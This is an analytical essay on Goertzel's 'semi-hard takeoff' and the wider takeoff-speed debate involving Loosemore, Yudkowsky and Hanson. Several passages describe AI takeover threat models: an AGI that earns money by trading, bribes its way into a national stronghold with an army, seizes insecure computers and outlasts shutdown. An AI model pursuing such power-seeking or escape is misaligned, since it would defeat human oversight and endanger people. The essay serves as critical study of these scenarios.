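# Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff: from human-level to superhuman AI over a few years

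## What is a semi-hard takeoff, and how would it unfold?

A semi-hard takeoff is a scenario in which an artificial intelligence (AI) of roughly human ability becomes vastly more intelligent than people over a few years, with help from companies, governments and individuals. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel described it in a blog post, *Semihard Takeoff* (24 September 2014). He considered it more likely than an AI going from harmless to all-powerful within minutes.

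Goertzel is an American computer scientist who heads the AI project SingularityNET. In *Dr. Ben Goertzel vs. Liron Shapira*, the podcaster Liron Shapira says Goertzel helped organise artificial general intelligence as a research field in the 2000s. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* credits him with popularising the term in 2007, at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind.

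Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI with the broad range of intellectual abilities that humans have. In a talk for the website Big Think, Goertzel contrasted it with AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that could win at the board game Go but could not walk down the street or add five and five. "Human-level" is a loose marker, though. The writer Calum Chace reports in *Never work with children or animals … or humans* that Goertzel has called it a useful yardstick for economists and sociologists but a less important one for mathematicians like himself. A takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and nobody can time it to the month without agreeing where it starts.

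The usual reason to expect AI to climb past human level is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than they can, and each improvement would lead to more. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Loosemore and Goertzel's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011) starts from that passage and defends it. The process is called recursive self-improvement when an AI improves its own design and so gets better at making further improvements. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats a feedback loop in software as the classic case, but allows that other parts of AI development could also have such loops.

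The terms "hard" and "soft" describe how fast an intelligence explosion happens. In a hard takeoff, also known as FOOM, the AI improves too fast for people to respond while it is happening. In a soft takeoff, they have time to respond. Authors draw the line in different places. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff*, a reference page from an online forum, says a hard takeoff would take minutes, days or months and a soft one years or decades. It says a takeoff might be soft because the learning algorithm demands more than the hardware can give, or because the AI has to wait for feedback from the real world, which arrives only in real time. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, also said a soft takeoff would take years, and added that people might still be arguing about when it began and ended.

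The speed of a takeoff is a separate question from its date, so someone could reject all of Goertzel's dates and still agree with him about the takeoff. Human-level AI could arrive next year, for example, and still take thirty years to become superhuman. Goertzel has written about both questions. His 2010 essay on reaching the Singularity in ten years is about the date. (By the Singularity, he means a period when technology changes too fast for an individual human mind to follow events even in outline.) His range of 2040 to 2060 is also about the date. He drew it from curves of technological progress, first in an essay on the morality of AI (Goertzel, 2002) and again in an abstract, *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis* (2011).

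### The 2014 definition and its numbers

Goertzel begins the 2014 post by describing a hard takeoff, a scenario he rejects. In it, an AGI of less than human intelligence becomes superhuman in five minutes, "or some other remarkably short period of time", by repeatedly rewriting its code and learning to rewrite it better each time, or by absorbing more hardware. He classes this as a very fast intelligence explosion, and points out that he and Loosemore had argued only that an explosion is probable, which leaves open whether it would be this fast.

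Goertzel doubts the five-minute version because somebody watching the system would probably notice if it ordered a lot of new hardware, did odd things on the network or used memory in a novel way. One reader called this a bad argument in the comments. Big AI systems often run for months, the reader wrote, including while the researchers are home asleep, and a slight change in a memory graph could be routine housekeeping by the computer. The reader added that the people able to shut the system down might not want to.

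The reader has a point about sleep, at least against a takeoff that finishes overnight. The remark about the plug is more interesting because Goertzel's own scenario depends on something very similar. A semi-hard takeoff goes ahead even though everyone can see it happening.

Goertzel defines a semi-hard takeoff as one in which an AGI takes "a few years" to get from slightly below human level to "massively superhuman intelligence", with various people, systems and institutions taking part in the process. He doesn't specify how far above human level counts as "massively" superhuman.

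Later in the post, Goertzel writes that an AGI that went from toddler level to human level in five years, and from human level to superhuman in five more, would be a FOOM on the time-scale of human history, even if it did not feel like one on the scale of a single life. These figures do not quite fit his definition, which, taken literally, describes a larger gain in less time. The second five-year period is the comparable one, and five years is a generous reading of "a few". That period also starts at human level instead of just under it, and ends at "superhuman" without the "massively".

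This matters little, because Goertzel uses the five-plus-five figures to show that even a slow-looking takeoff is abrupt by historical standards, and does not present them as a forecast. He seems to have had in mind a takeoff of between about three years and a little over five, without having worked it out more precisely.

By the LessWrong Wiki's definition, or Vinge's, a takeoff that lasts a few years is a soft takeoff. Goertzel's term makes sense as a middle category only if "hard" means minutes and "soft" means decades. "Semi-hard" mostly adds emphasis. He wanted to reject the idea of a five-minute takeoff without sounding like a sceptic, and he ends the post by predicting something "a lot faster than AI skeptics would want to accept".

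### From the trading floor to Azerbaijan

Goertzel then considers how a cunning, power-hungry AGI no smarter than a person would try to gain power. It would probably judge a sudden attempt to take over the world too risky. Without a large advantage in intelligence, it could fail, so it would start by acquiring money.

The obvious place for the AGI to make money is the financial markets. Human-level ability alone would give it no special edge there, since the markets are full of human traders. Goertzel says the AGI could gain an edge by tying its mind tightly to statistical and machine-learning software and to databases of financial, economic and news data, which would let it recognise patterns better than its human competitors. "Human-level" in this scenario therefore means human-level in general reasoning, with some abilities well above that.

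The AGI uses the profits to set up a stronghold in a country whose leaders can be bribed, such as Azerbaijan in Goertzel's example. It pays and educates a large number of people to work for it while it continues researching how to make itself more intelligent. The country looks like a success story to outsiders. It attacks nobody and climbs out of poverty by trading, selling software and patenting inventions. Like most countries, it builds armed forces for self-defence. In Goertzel's scenario it also has nuclear weapons, though he leaves open whether the AGI helped to make them.

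Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a third world war by launching a nuclear attack on a well-armed country whose only offence was to become clever and wealthy. In his scenario, the AGI therefore keeps earning money and improving at its own pace, and it goes from human-level to massively superhuman intelligence in its "comfy Azerbaijani stronghold".

This account of deterrence is too quick, because Goertzel considers only a nuclear strike and governments have milder options. They could freeze the trading accounts, stop the sale of computer chips to the country, or sabotage its data centres. A human-level AGI that still needs hardware and income from abroad looks quite vulnerable to such pressure. Goertzel might reply that governments would have little reason to put pressure on a quiet, prosperous trading partner, and that the countries doing business with it would object. That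 is plausible, but the scenario then depends on foreign governments staying relaxed for several years. Goertzel does say that this is one scenario among many, and his argument doesn't depend on the country being Azerbaijan.

Goertzel also gives no timetable for any of the steps. He does not reach his estimate of a few years by adding up how long each would take, though that seems a reasonable guess for buying a government and training a workforce. His arguments about speed are in his 2011 article with Loosemore.

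The post also describes a second route, which is much less colourful but in hindsight more important. Goertzel writes that an early AGI probably "won't even need to TRY". Once such systems can do really useful work, companies, governments and other organisations will push hard to use them as thoroughly as they can, for economic efficiency and for scientific and media prestige. The AGI needs no plan or wish for power, because its users spread it through society until nobody can feasibly get rid of it. Goertzel thinks that stopping the process would take a worldwide anti-AI dictatorship or a war that destroyed modern society.

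This route needs far fewer assumptions than the one through Azerbaijan. It requires only that organisations compete and that AGI is useful to them. It also explains why people wouldn't shut the AGI down, since those who could do so profit from keeping it running. It explains less about how the AGI becomes more intelligent. Wide use makes a system hard to remove but doesn't by itself make it smarter. For that, the AGI or its owners have to put money and machines back into AI research. Goertzel says only that the AGI will keep growing in intelligence and power with the help of the institutions around it.

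### How Goertzel's terms shifted

Goertzel had been writing about hard takeoffs for twelve years before he added semi-hard takeoff as a middle category, and he did not always mean the same thing by "hard takeoff". In his May 2002 essay, he defined it by its cause, a roughly human-level AGI turning some of its attention to its own code to make itself more intelligent. In theory, its intelligence would then grow exponentially. He added that nobody could estimate the exponent, which sets how steep the curve is, and that the process might run into unforeseen limits. He reported that some people who found a hard takeoff plausible expected it to take minutes or hours, while others expected it to take years.

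By 2007, speed had become part of the meaning. That year, in *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*, Bugaj and Goertzel discussed how people should teach ethics to early AGIs, which depends heavily on how long the teaching can last. They described a soft takeoff as one slow enough for people to keep interacting with the AGI throughout. It might be slow because the AGI's designers had limited its software or hardware, or it might happen to be slow without any safeguards. For a hard takeoff, they quoted guesses from "a few milliseconds to weeks or months". Once it began, people and the AGI could not keep adjusting how they treated each other, so nearly everything would depend on what the AGI was like at the start.

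Bugaj and Goertzel had no category between hard and soft takeoff. In Goertzel's terminology, an AGI that took three years to improve itself to superhuman level would have been a hard takeoff in 2002, a soft takeoff in 2007, and a semi-hard takeoff in 2014, so the year matters when quoting him on "hard takeoff".

Goertzel's writings in between contain most of his reasoning about the subject but don't use the new term. On 29 October 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), a criticism of the research group around Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected a fast takeoff. The essay, also published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes hard takeoffs as events in which AGIs "recursively self-improve and massively increase their intelligence", again with no time limit. The article with Loosemore followed in March 2011, and the abstract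 with "hard takeoff" in its title appeared that summer, apparently on 1 July. In January 2012 Goertzel began a published exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director of the Singularity Institute. Muehlhauser opened the *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012) with a list of points on which the two seemed to agree, one of which mentioned "a slow or hard takeoff" but nothing in between. The earliest known use of "semi-hard takeoff", in either spelling, is in the post of 24 September 2014.

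Goertzel still described a hard takeoff as possible in a Big Think talk that almost certainly came after the 2014 post. He said that the first human-level AGI might be decades away, and that after it "you may see" a hard takeoff, with intelligence rising "literally day by day" as the system rewrites its own mind. The talk is undated, but early 2017 is a fair guess. It mentions AlphaGo, and Big Think's introduction calls *AGI Revolution*, published in 2016, his most recent book. The talk's number on Big Think's site is also close to that of a podcast Big Think made with him, *The State of the Art of Artificial General Intelligence*, dated 11 February 2017.

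Goertzel may have changed his mind about speed less than it seems. Gains can be visible every day even if the climb takes years. An ability that grew by half a percent a day would need a little under four years to multiply a thousandfold. The change in mechanism is harder to explain away. In the talk, the AGI learns programming and cognitive science, makes 10,000 copies of itself, some of them much more intelligent than the original, and builds its own successors. His account of how it improves no longer includes the companies and governments that did so much of the work in 2014. That may be only because he was speaking briefly to a general audience. In a later interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Ben Goertzel on "Superintelligence"*, he predicted human-level AGI by 2029 and said that superintelligence could follow within a few years, the same figure he gave in 2014.

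## Why would the climb take years rather than minutes?

In their 2011 article, Loosemore and Goertzel argue that an intelligence explosion is probable, but they don't argue that it would last for years. A reader has to assemble the case for years rather than minutes from their concessions and their critics' writing.

### Where the explosion starts and how far it goes

Loosemore and Goertzel measure the climb from the point when an AGI understands its own design well enough to improve it and "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory". A household robot with general intelligence would not count. If the AGI cannot do the research, people still have to, and the speed of their thinking limits progress.

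The finishing line is 100H to 1,000H, where 1H is human-level general intelligence. Loosemore and Goertzel admit that nobody has a precise scale for this, and they explain the unit mostly by research output: a 1,000H system would make discoveries a thousand times as fast as people do. If the whole factor were speed, they suggest, an AGI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. (A day at that speed is worth a little under three years of human thought, which would be quick even for Einstein.)

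They set no time limit for getting from one end to the other. In their view, even a climb that took a century would be "an explosion of sorts", because it would change the world for the rest of history.

### Sandberg's list

Most of the article responds to a list of possible limiting factors that the futurist Anders Sandberg posted to the Extropy mailing list in January 2011. He was writing about a workshop where people had disagreed about how fast AI would improve itself. Some expected it to happen so fast that the winner would take all, and others expected a pace slow enough for several superintelligent systems to emerge. Sandberg asked what would most limit "how fast intelligence can amplify itself" and offered seven candidates: economic growth, investment, gathering empirical information, software complexity, hardware, bandwidth and speed-of-light delays.

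Sandberg was asking how fast an explosion would be, but Loosemore and Goertzel treat his list of factors as a case against any explosion at all, and promise a "clear refutation" of it (a "clear counterargument" in the version printed in Eden, Moor and colleagues' 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*). A factor that fails to prevent an explosion can still stretch it from a week to a decade.

Their reply on economic growth and investment, which seems right, is that a working AGI would attract money in any economy. Japan's economy was stagnant at the time, but they had no doubt that its government and companies would pay to develop a powerful AGI if somebody demonstrated one. Governments would also fear that a rival might develop one first, and could spend on the scale of the Apollo programme.

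Bandwidth, the amount of data a channel can carry, could limit communication between AGIs or within one. AGIs might have to wait to talk to each other, but research divides into so many parts that a waiting AGI could nearly always work on another part. The internal problem is harder because, if every part of working memory must connect to every other part, enlarging it soon takes an impractical number of connections. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that this might limit how deeply an AGI can think, but reply that it could still think faster than a human, since neurons signal only about once a millisecond, which is very slow for electronics. They also argue that silicon and copper should allow a thousandfold speed-up over the brain's chemical signalling before light-speed delays cause trouble.

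This argument has a gap because it measures the room for improvement from the brain, but the first AGI will presumably run on silicon from the start. If the AGI needs all the speed of its chips to think at a human pace, it has already used up that room.

They discuss software complexity briefly, arguing that an AGI that understood its code as well as a person could probably improve it further than people had, since it could connect itself directly to programming tools. If the software still proved too difficult to improve, the AGI "could always leave the software alone and develop faster hardware".

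### Waiting for experiments

An AGI developing faster hardware has to do experiments, and some experiments are slow. Loosemore and Goertzel give the example of waiting for a silicon crystal to grow to study how chips are made. Adding researchers may not speed up such an experiment. But a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from a quick experiment on a tiny scale, and nobody can tell in advance how often that would work.

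Their main argument is that companies complain that research staff are scarce and expensive, but "do not complain that nature is just too slow". It would be an odd coincidence if laboratories were short of scientists and had also reached the maximum speed of experiments. Experiments could therefore probably go faster, and more scientists would find out how.

The blog Bayesian Investor answered this in a review of the book *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013). The lack of complaints proves little, because complaining would not make nature any faster. The coincidence can be explained by how a sensible laboratory spends its money, which is wherever it buys the most progress. If experiments are as hard to speed up as researchers are to find, both will hold the laboratory back at once. The reviewer thought slow experiments would not prevent a thousandfold gain over a century, but were an important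 obstacle to one within days or weeks.

Waiting for experiments limits how much an AGI could speed up research by thinking faster. Suppose a research project spends a tenth of its time waiting for experiments and the rest on thinking. If the thinking becomes a thousand times faster, the whole project becomes only about ten times faster, because the waiting remains. If waiting takes up half the time, the project becomes only about twice as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, and *Why AI may not foom*, a post on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to self-improving AI. To make research a thousand times faster, an AGI would have to speed up the experiments about as much as the thinking, or find ways to do without them.

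Loosemore and Goertzel partly concede this near the end of their 2011 article. They write that a 1,000H AGI might produce a thousand years of science in one year, assuming that the speed of experiments did not become a significant factor, which is a big assumption. Slow experiments are the best reason to expect the climb to take years rather than minutes, so the reviewer's objection to the article supports Goertzel's 2014 position better than the article does.

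### Hardware and the number of copies

Hardware matters early on because it determines how many copies of the AGI can run. Human experts take decades to train, and each new one starts from nothing. Once one AGI becomes an expert, its owners can make as many copies as their machines can run. Loosemore and Goertzel consider this copying one of the most important mechanisms in an intelligence explosion.

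If the first AGI needs a world-class supercomputer, they estimate that a massive effort might produce hundreds of such machines, but probably not a million in a couple of years. A few hundred copies would be more like a good-sized laboratory than a whole profession, so research would go slowly until hardware became cheaper. The owners could then run more copies, which would help design even better hardware. If the first AGI ran on ordinary computers, there would be no slow start.

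The article gives only two figures for the speed of the early climb, and they reflect this difference. The first AGI might take five years to double its intelligence if it needed a very expensive supercomputer with unusual hardware and its owners moved slowly. It might take two months if it were open-source software on ordinary machines, so that doubling required only more hardware and modest changes to the code. Loosemore and Goertzel describe this as a fairly minor difference in the underlying process, though a large one for the people living through it. They do not say which case is more likely.

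### Adding up the doublings

Each of those figures covers only one doubling, but going from 1H to about 1,000H takes ten (2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024). The totals below are an illustration and do not come from Goertzel or Loosemore.

| First doubling | Total if every doubling takes equally long | Total if each takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 50 years | about 10 years |
| Two months | 20 months | about 4 months |

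None of these is quite "a few years". To reach 1,000H in three years, an AGI would have to double its intelligence about every 3.6 months. Or the first doubling could take 18 months, and each later one half as long as the one before. Both are possible, but the 2011 article gives no reason to favour them over the other cases, and Goertzel did not give a doubling time in 2014.

Shrinking doubling times would also make the takeoff feel soft to people at first and hard at the end. In the ten-year case, the first doubling takes half of the total time and the tenth takes less than four days. The AGI goes from 32H to 1,024H in under four months.

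Whether each doubling takes less time than the last depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. *Why AI may not foom* models the possible improvements as a list, best value first, divided into groups that each double the quality of the software. An AI that is twice as intelligent works twice as fast, so if each group is twice as hard as the last, the doubling time stays the same. If the difficulty more than doubles, the doublings take longer. The doubling time halves at every step only if the improvements don't get any harder, which looks optimistic.

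The post also estimates a doubling time. It assumes that AI research began in 2000 and produces an AGI in 2080 that is as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. The software then contains 80 years of research, and the AGI adds another year's worth every year, a gain of about 1.3 per cent. The post concludes that doubling would take around 58 years (the exact answer is nearer 55). But measuring software quality in years of work implies that the software of 2080 is only twice as good as that of 2040, which seems far too little. The estimate also holds hardware fixed, although in the same model an AGI with twice the hardware is twice as intelligent, and its owners could buy more.

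A 2018 blog post from Princeton University's technology policy centre, CITP, gives a reason to expect doublings to take longer. Over more than thirty years, computing power and chess algorithms improved exponentially, but the ratings of chess programs rose roughly linearly. Designing machines might be similar. If the rate of improvement is proportional only to the logarithm of the machine's intelligence, then there is no explosion, because intelligence after time *T* grows like *T* log *T*, barely faster than linearly.

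The chess example is weaker than it looks because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8. When ratings rise in a straight line, the odds of beating a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. General intelligence has no agreed scale, so the same progress could look like steady doubling or very slow growth, depending on the scale chosen.

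### Falling back on hardware

Loosemore and Goertzel's replies to Sandberg are mostly reasonable individually, but together they are circular. If the software is too hard to improve, they say, the AGI can develop faster hardware. That requires experiments, and if the experiments are slow, they say a more intelligent AGI will think of quicker ones. But the extra intelligence was supposed to come from the faster hardware.

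Progress is still possible despite this circle, since a small advance in one area helps the others, but the circle makes a thousandfold jump within minutes hard to believe. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* separates designing better chips from producing more of them, and an AGI can't use a new design until a factory has made the chips. The record of human engineers gives a rough benchmark. Princeton CITP puts the doubling time of computing power at 18 months over several decades, and at that rate a thousandfold gain takes 15 years. An AGI that relied on hardware alone would have to improve it five times as fast to achieve the same gain in three years.

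Loosemore and Goertzel hope that nanotechnology would speed up the climb, but a reader of Goertzel's 2014 post suggested that this too has a limit. Citing an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, the reader wrote that energy requirements would hold the growth of such hardware to roughly the speed of biology, so runaway self-copying machines would take about as long to spread as a pandemic.

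A commenter in LessWrong's thread about the 2011 article *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* raised a more mathematical objection. Circuit design involves the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It belongs to a class called NP-complete problems. Nobody knows a method that always solves these quickly, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If no quick method exists, as most computer scientists expect, each generation of faster chips may help less in designing the next one. The commenter had become less convinced that this was a serious barrier, but thought that pointing to better hardware was not enough.

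The difficulty of finding the best possible circuit probably isn't a serious barrier, because engineers only need a better one, and approximate methods have worked well for decades. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that doublings will keep getting shorter, but it gives little reason to think they will stop.

Another commenter asked why faster thinking should speed up discovery so much, since people also use their intelligence to make faster chips and nobody calls that an explosion. But faster chips would make an AGI think faster, which they don't do for human engineers. The commenter's stronger objection is that thinking for longer doesn't produce new data, which takes feedback from the real world and a good deal of luck.

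Peter Bishop, a professional futurist, wrote a commentary on Loosemore and Goertzel's chapter that left the technical details to others and examined their assumptions. He doubted that an AGI would have to understand its own design. People do not understand how their own intelligence works, and they might build an AGI without finding out. If it were a neural network, which learns from examples instead of following a programmer's rules, perhaps neither its makers nor the AGI could explain its judgements.

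This objection was good in 2012 and is stronger now that the leading AI systems are neural networks. But it does not rule out an explosion, because an AGI could improve itself the way developers improve neural networks without fully understanding them. They change something, train the system again and check whether it does better. Each trial takes time and computing power, so an AGI that did not understand itself would probably improve more slowly than one that did.

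Bishop also complained that Loosemore and Goertzel would not say how fast an explosion has to be. By his count, humans took some 50,000 years to create another intelligence, and he saw no basis for predicting an explosive rate after that: "Development? Probably. Explosive development? Who knows?" The 50,000 years are a weak guide, since nobody was trying for nearly all of that time. But he is right that the article should specify a rate and doesn't.

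### Noticing the takeoff and slowing it down

One reader pointed out that Goertzel's argument from observers in *Semihard Takeoff* fails if the developers are not watching or do not want to stop the AI. Another reader had suggested an automatic circuit breaker in case the developers are not watching. An AI that rebelled before it was superintelligent would still need many rounds of self-improvement, and these could trip the breaker.

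If the developers do not want to stop, observers make a takeoff longer only by interfering. The presence of observers is therefore a better reason to doubt that a takeoff would be secret than to doubt that it would be fast.

*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) proposed deliberately keeping the early stages of self-improvement relatively slow and involving people closely in them. The AGI would have a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about changes to itself, even if it then improved more slowly than it could. Goertzel and Pitt were less sure how fast self-improvement would go without such measures than Goertzel sounded two years later. They wrote that nobody had experimented with the process, and that it might run into unknown bottlenecks or unknown ways of accelerating.

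They also recommended developing AGI sooner, because they reasoned that the same ideas would produce slower progress on the computers of 2012 than on those of ten or twenty years later. This fits the argument about copies, because an AGI that arrives while hardware is scarce cannot multiply quickly.

If Goertzel and Pitt are right, the speed of a takeoff is partly a choice, and careful developers might make it last a few years. But they would have to keep making that choice while others competed with them. Goertzel and Pitt argue that a worldwide ban on AGI would fail once AGI's promise was obvious, because some countries would keep developing it to gain an advantage. Those countries would have the same reason to skip the consultations. In 2011, Loosemore and Goertzel predicted that governments would spare no effort to build the first full AGI "before the other side does".

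## How does it differ from Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson had been arguing about takeoffs for years when Goertzel named the semi-hard takeoff in 2014. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a single AI to far surpass the rest of the world within weeks or less. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this very unlikely. They debated it on a blog in late 2008 and in person in June 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) includes both debates.

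They disagreed mainly about whether a takeoff would be local, with one project or system pulling far ahead of everyone else. In 2008 Hanson gave less than a 1 per cent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He thought Yudkowsky's figure was over 10 per cent. Goertzel agrees with each of them about some things:

| | Yudkowsky | Goertzel | Hanson |
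|---|---|---|---|
| How long does it last? | Hours to weeks | A few years | A few years at most to reach a much faster rate of growth |
| Does one project pull ahead? | Yes | It could | Almost certainly not |
| What drives it? | An AI improving its own mind | An AGI improving itself with help from people and institutions | Many parties innovating, trading and copying |
| What is the main danger? | An AI with the wrong goals | People misusing near-human AGI | Competition producing minds with values unlike ours, which he would accept |

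### Yudkowsky and the uranium pile

Yudkowsky notes that human brains have stayed much the same while human knowledge has grown. An AI capable of recursive self-improvement would not be limited by a fixed mind. He compares self-improvement to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a constant mind does the improving, ability *y* grows linearly, *y* = *mt*. If the improvements feed back into the improver, ability grows at a rate proportional to its current level, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so growth is exponential, *y* = e<sup>*mt*</sup>.

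Yudkowsky thought a real AI's self-improvement would either run out of useful changes quickly or explode. For it to improve at a pace comfortable for people, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he called flying through the "soft takeoff keyhole".

Yudkowsky thought unused hardware could make the jump abrupt. He imagined an AGI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it already had in mind, until it took over the internet's badly defended computers or legally rented a lot more computing power. He suggested that 10,000 times as much computing power might make an AI only ten times as fast at improving itself, but every later improvement would also run on the larger hardware. A key insight could have a similar effect. Once an AI understood the theory of AI as well as human researchers do, it could redesign its own methods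 instead of tidying up its code, and Yudkowsky expected the real FOOM to begin at that point.

Taken together, his figures imply a slower takeoff than he concludes. A tenfold speed-up would shorten fifty years to five, which is roughly Goertzel's range. Anything faster would require the improvements to compound afterwards, and people disagree about how fast they would do so.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to state the disagreement more precisely. He asked how large the "returns on cognitive reinvestment" are, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by putting its gains back into improving itself. He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. In a chain reaction, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and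 grows exponentially if it is above one. Fermi's reactor reached a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes.

Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI in these terms:

- If *k* is below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further gain costs far more effort than the last, and reinvestment soon achieves almost nothing.
- If *k* is slightly above one, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single AI contributes more than a small part of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.
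- If *k* is well above one on short time-scales, there is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion partly from evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so greater intelligence does not seem to become drastically harder to reach. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified", but defended a longer one. He also pointed out that humans could never use the gains from farming or science to make their brains larger or faster, whereas an AI could.

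The pile also depended on a slow component, the roughly 0.6 per cent of neutrons that came out late. Without them, *k* would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. Their delay kept the doubling time at two minutes. If the pile had reached 1.0006 without them, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. In Yudkowsky's explosion, the AI keeps improving without the slow parts of the economy, such as new chip factories. He meant the pile only as an illustration, but it also fits Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff, in which the AI still depends on people and institutions, much as the pile depended on its late neutrons.

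### Five minutes or five weeks?

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky said that by "fast" he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Goertzel's "5 minutes" is therefore unfair to him, even as an example of a very short time, since a week is about 2,000 times as long. Yudkowsky did mention five minutes in 2008, but as the time in which a successful AI might spread onto 5,000 times as much hardware, not the time from human level to superintelligence.

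Goertzel's objection that somebody would notice works better against Yudkowsky's real figure of three weeks. That would give people some chance to notice and respond, which hardly anyone could do in five minutes.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts Yudkowsky's whole process at anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts measuring. Yudkowsky later allowed that developers might scale an AI to somewhat above human level without any self-improvement, and that it might stay there for a while before a FOOM. The total could then be about the same as Goertzel's few years, but the AI would spend most of that time at the level it had reached through scaling. They would still disagree about the last stage, because Goertzel expects people and institutions to be involved throughout, while Yudkowsky expects an AI to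 stop needing them.

### Hanson and the doubling economy

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use each tool in a set to improve the others. It would sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements to itself until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

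Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his team showed off video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought Engelbart already had the big ideas but lacked the thousands of small ones that a large community of builders and users produces over time.

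For the same reason, Hanson doubts that one AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. A project needs supplies and ideas from others, and others can copy what works. He argued that this has become more true over time. Early humans displaced their rivals almost completely, while farming spread about half by farmers moving in and half by their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained an early advantage from the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. In the 2011 debate, he compared a lone superintelligence in a basement to a James Bond villain who invents everything on a private island.

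Yudkowsky replied that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other, so they resembled trading partners less than they resembled species, which share genes only among themselves. This was a reasonable answer in 2011, but it depended on how AI researchers worked at the time, which can change.

The label "gradualist", sometimes applied to Hanson, fits how widely he expects growth to be spread but not how fast he expects it to be. He counted four earlier times when growth sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He predicted from their timing that another such change would take "a few years at most" and leave the world economy doubling every week to month. According to Yudkowsky, he had earlier predicted a doubling time of between a month and a year, in a 1998 paper.

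At about 3 per cent growth a year, the economy takes over twenty years to double and more than two centuries to grow a thousandfold. If it doubled every month, it would grow a thousandfold in ten months. Even growth described as "gradual" could therefore be alarmingly fast for the people living through it.

In Hanson's account, growth comes more from additional workers than from higher intelligence. He expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Companies could then use computers as skilled labour, and the workforce would grow as fast as factories could make computers. These doublings therefore differ from those in Loosemore and Goertzel's article, because the world economy could grow a thousandfold without any mind reaching 2H, let alone 1,000H.

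Yudkowsky objected that this leaves out the most important change, minds smarter than any human. He also distrusted the extrapolation. Computing power had grown at a steady rate while human engineers did the work, and he saw no reason for the rate to stay the same when something faster replaced them. Hanson himself was not very confident in the pattern, and saw a quarter to a half chance that it would not continue roughly as before.

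### Is there room in the middle?

Goertzel's semi-hard takeoff lasts a few years, about as long as the change in growth that Hanson predicted. The AGI improves itself, as Yudkowsky's does, but depends on markets, staff and governments while doing so. *Semihard Takeoff* describes two scenarios that differ on whether one project pulls ahead. In one, organisations everywhere rush to use AGI, and the gains could spread widely, as Hanson expects. In the other, an AGI buys a small country and becomes superintelligent there, so the takeoff is local, like Yudkowsky's, but slower.

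Hanson's argument about UberTool is a strong objection to Goertzel's small-country scenario. Goertzel's AGI sells software and patents inventions while privately working on its own intelligence. This is more or less UberTool's business plan, except that the AGI also has an army. Selling things gives knowledge away, because patents describe inventions publicly, customers can study the software, and some of the many people the AGI trains will leave. If one group can build a human-level AGI, others are probably close behind, and their AGIs will compete in the same markets. But if the AGI isolates itself to prevent copying, it loses the trade that was paying for its research.

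The AGI could keep its most valuable discoveries secret and sell only products based on them, as many companies do. It could also run many copies of itself, giving it more labour than Engelbart's small team had. These advantages might preserve a lead, but Goertzel doesn't explain why the lead would last for several years or grow.

Yudkowsky's best objection is that the AGI would need people less with every improvement, until it no longer needed them. Goertzel's few years would then be the time it takes to reach that point, and a hard takeoff would follow. Yudkowsky's analogy is Fermi's uranium pile, where a difference of only 0.6 per cent in *k*, the neutron multiplication factor, separated doubling every two minutes from doubling every tenth of a second. Fermi could stay on the safe side because he had control rods and understood the physics far better than anyone understands AI.

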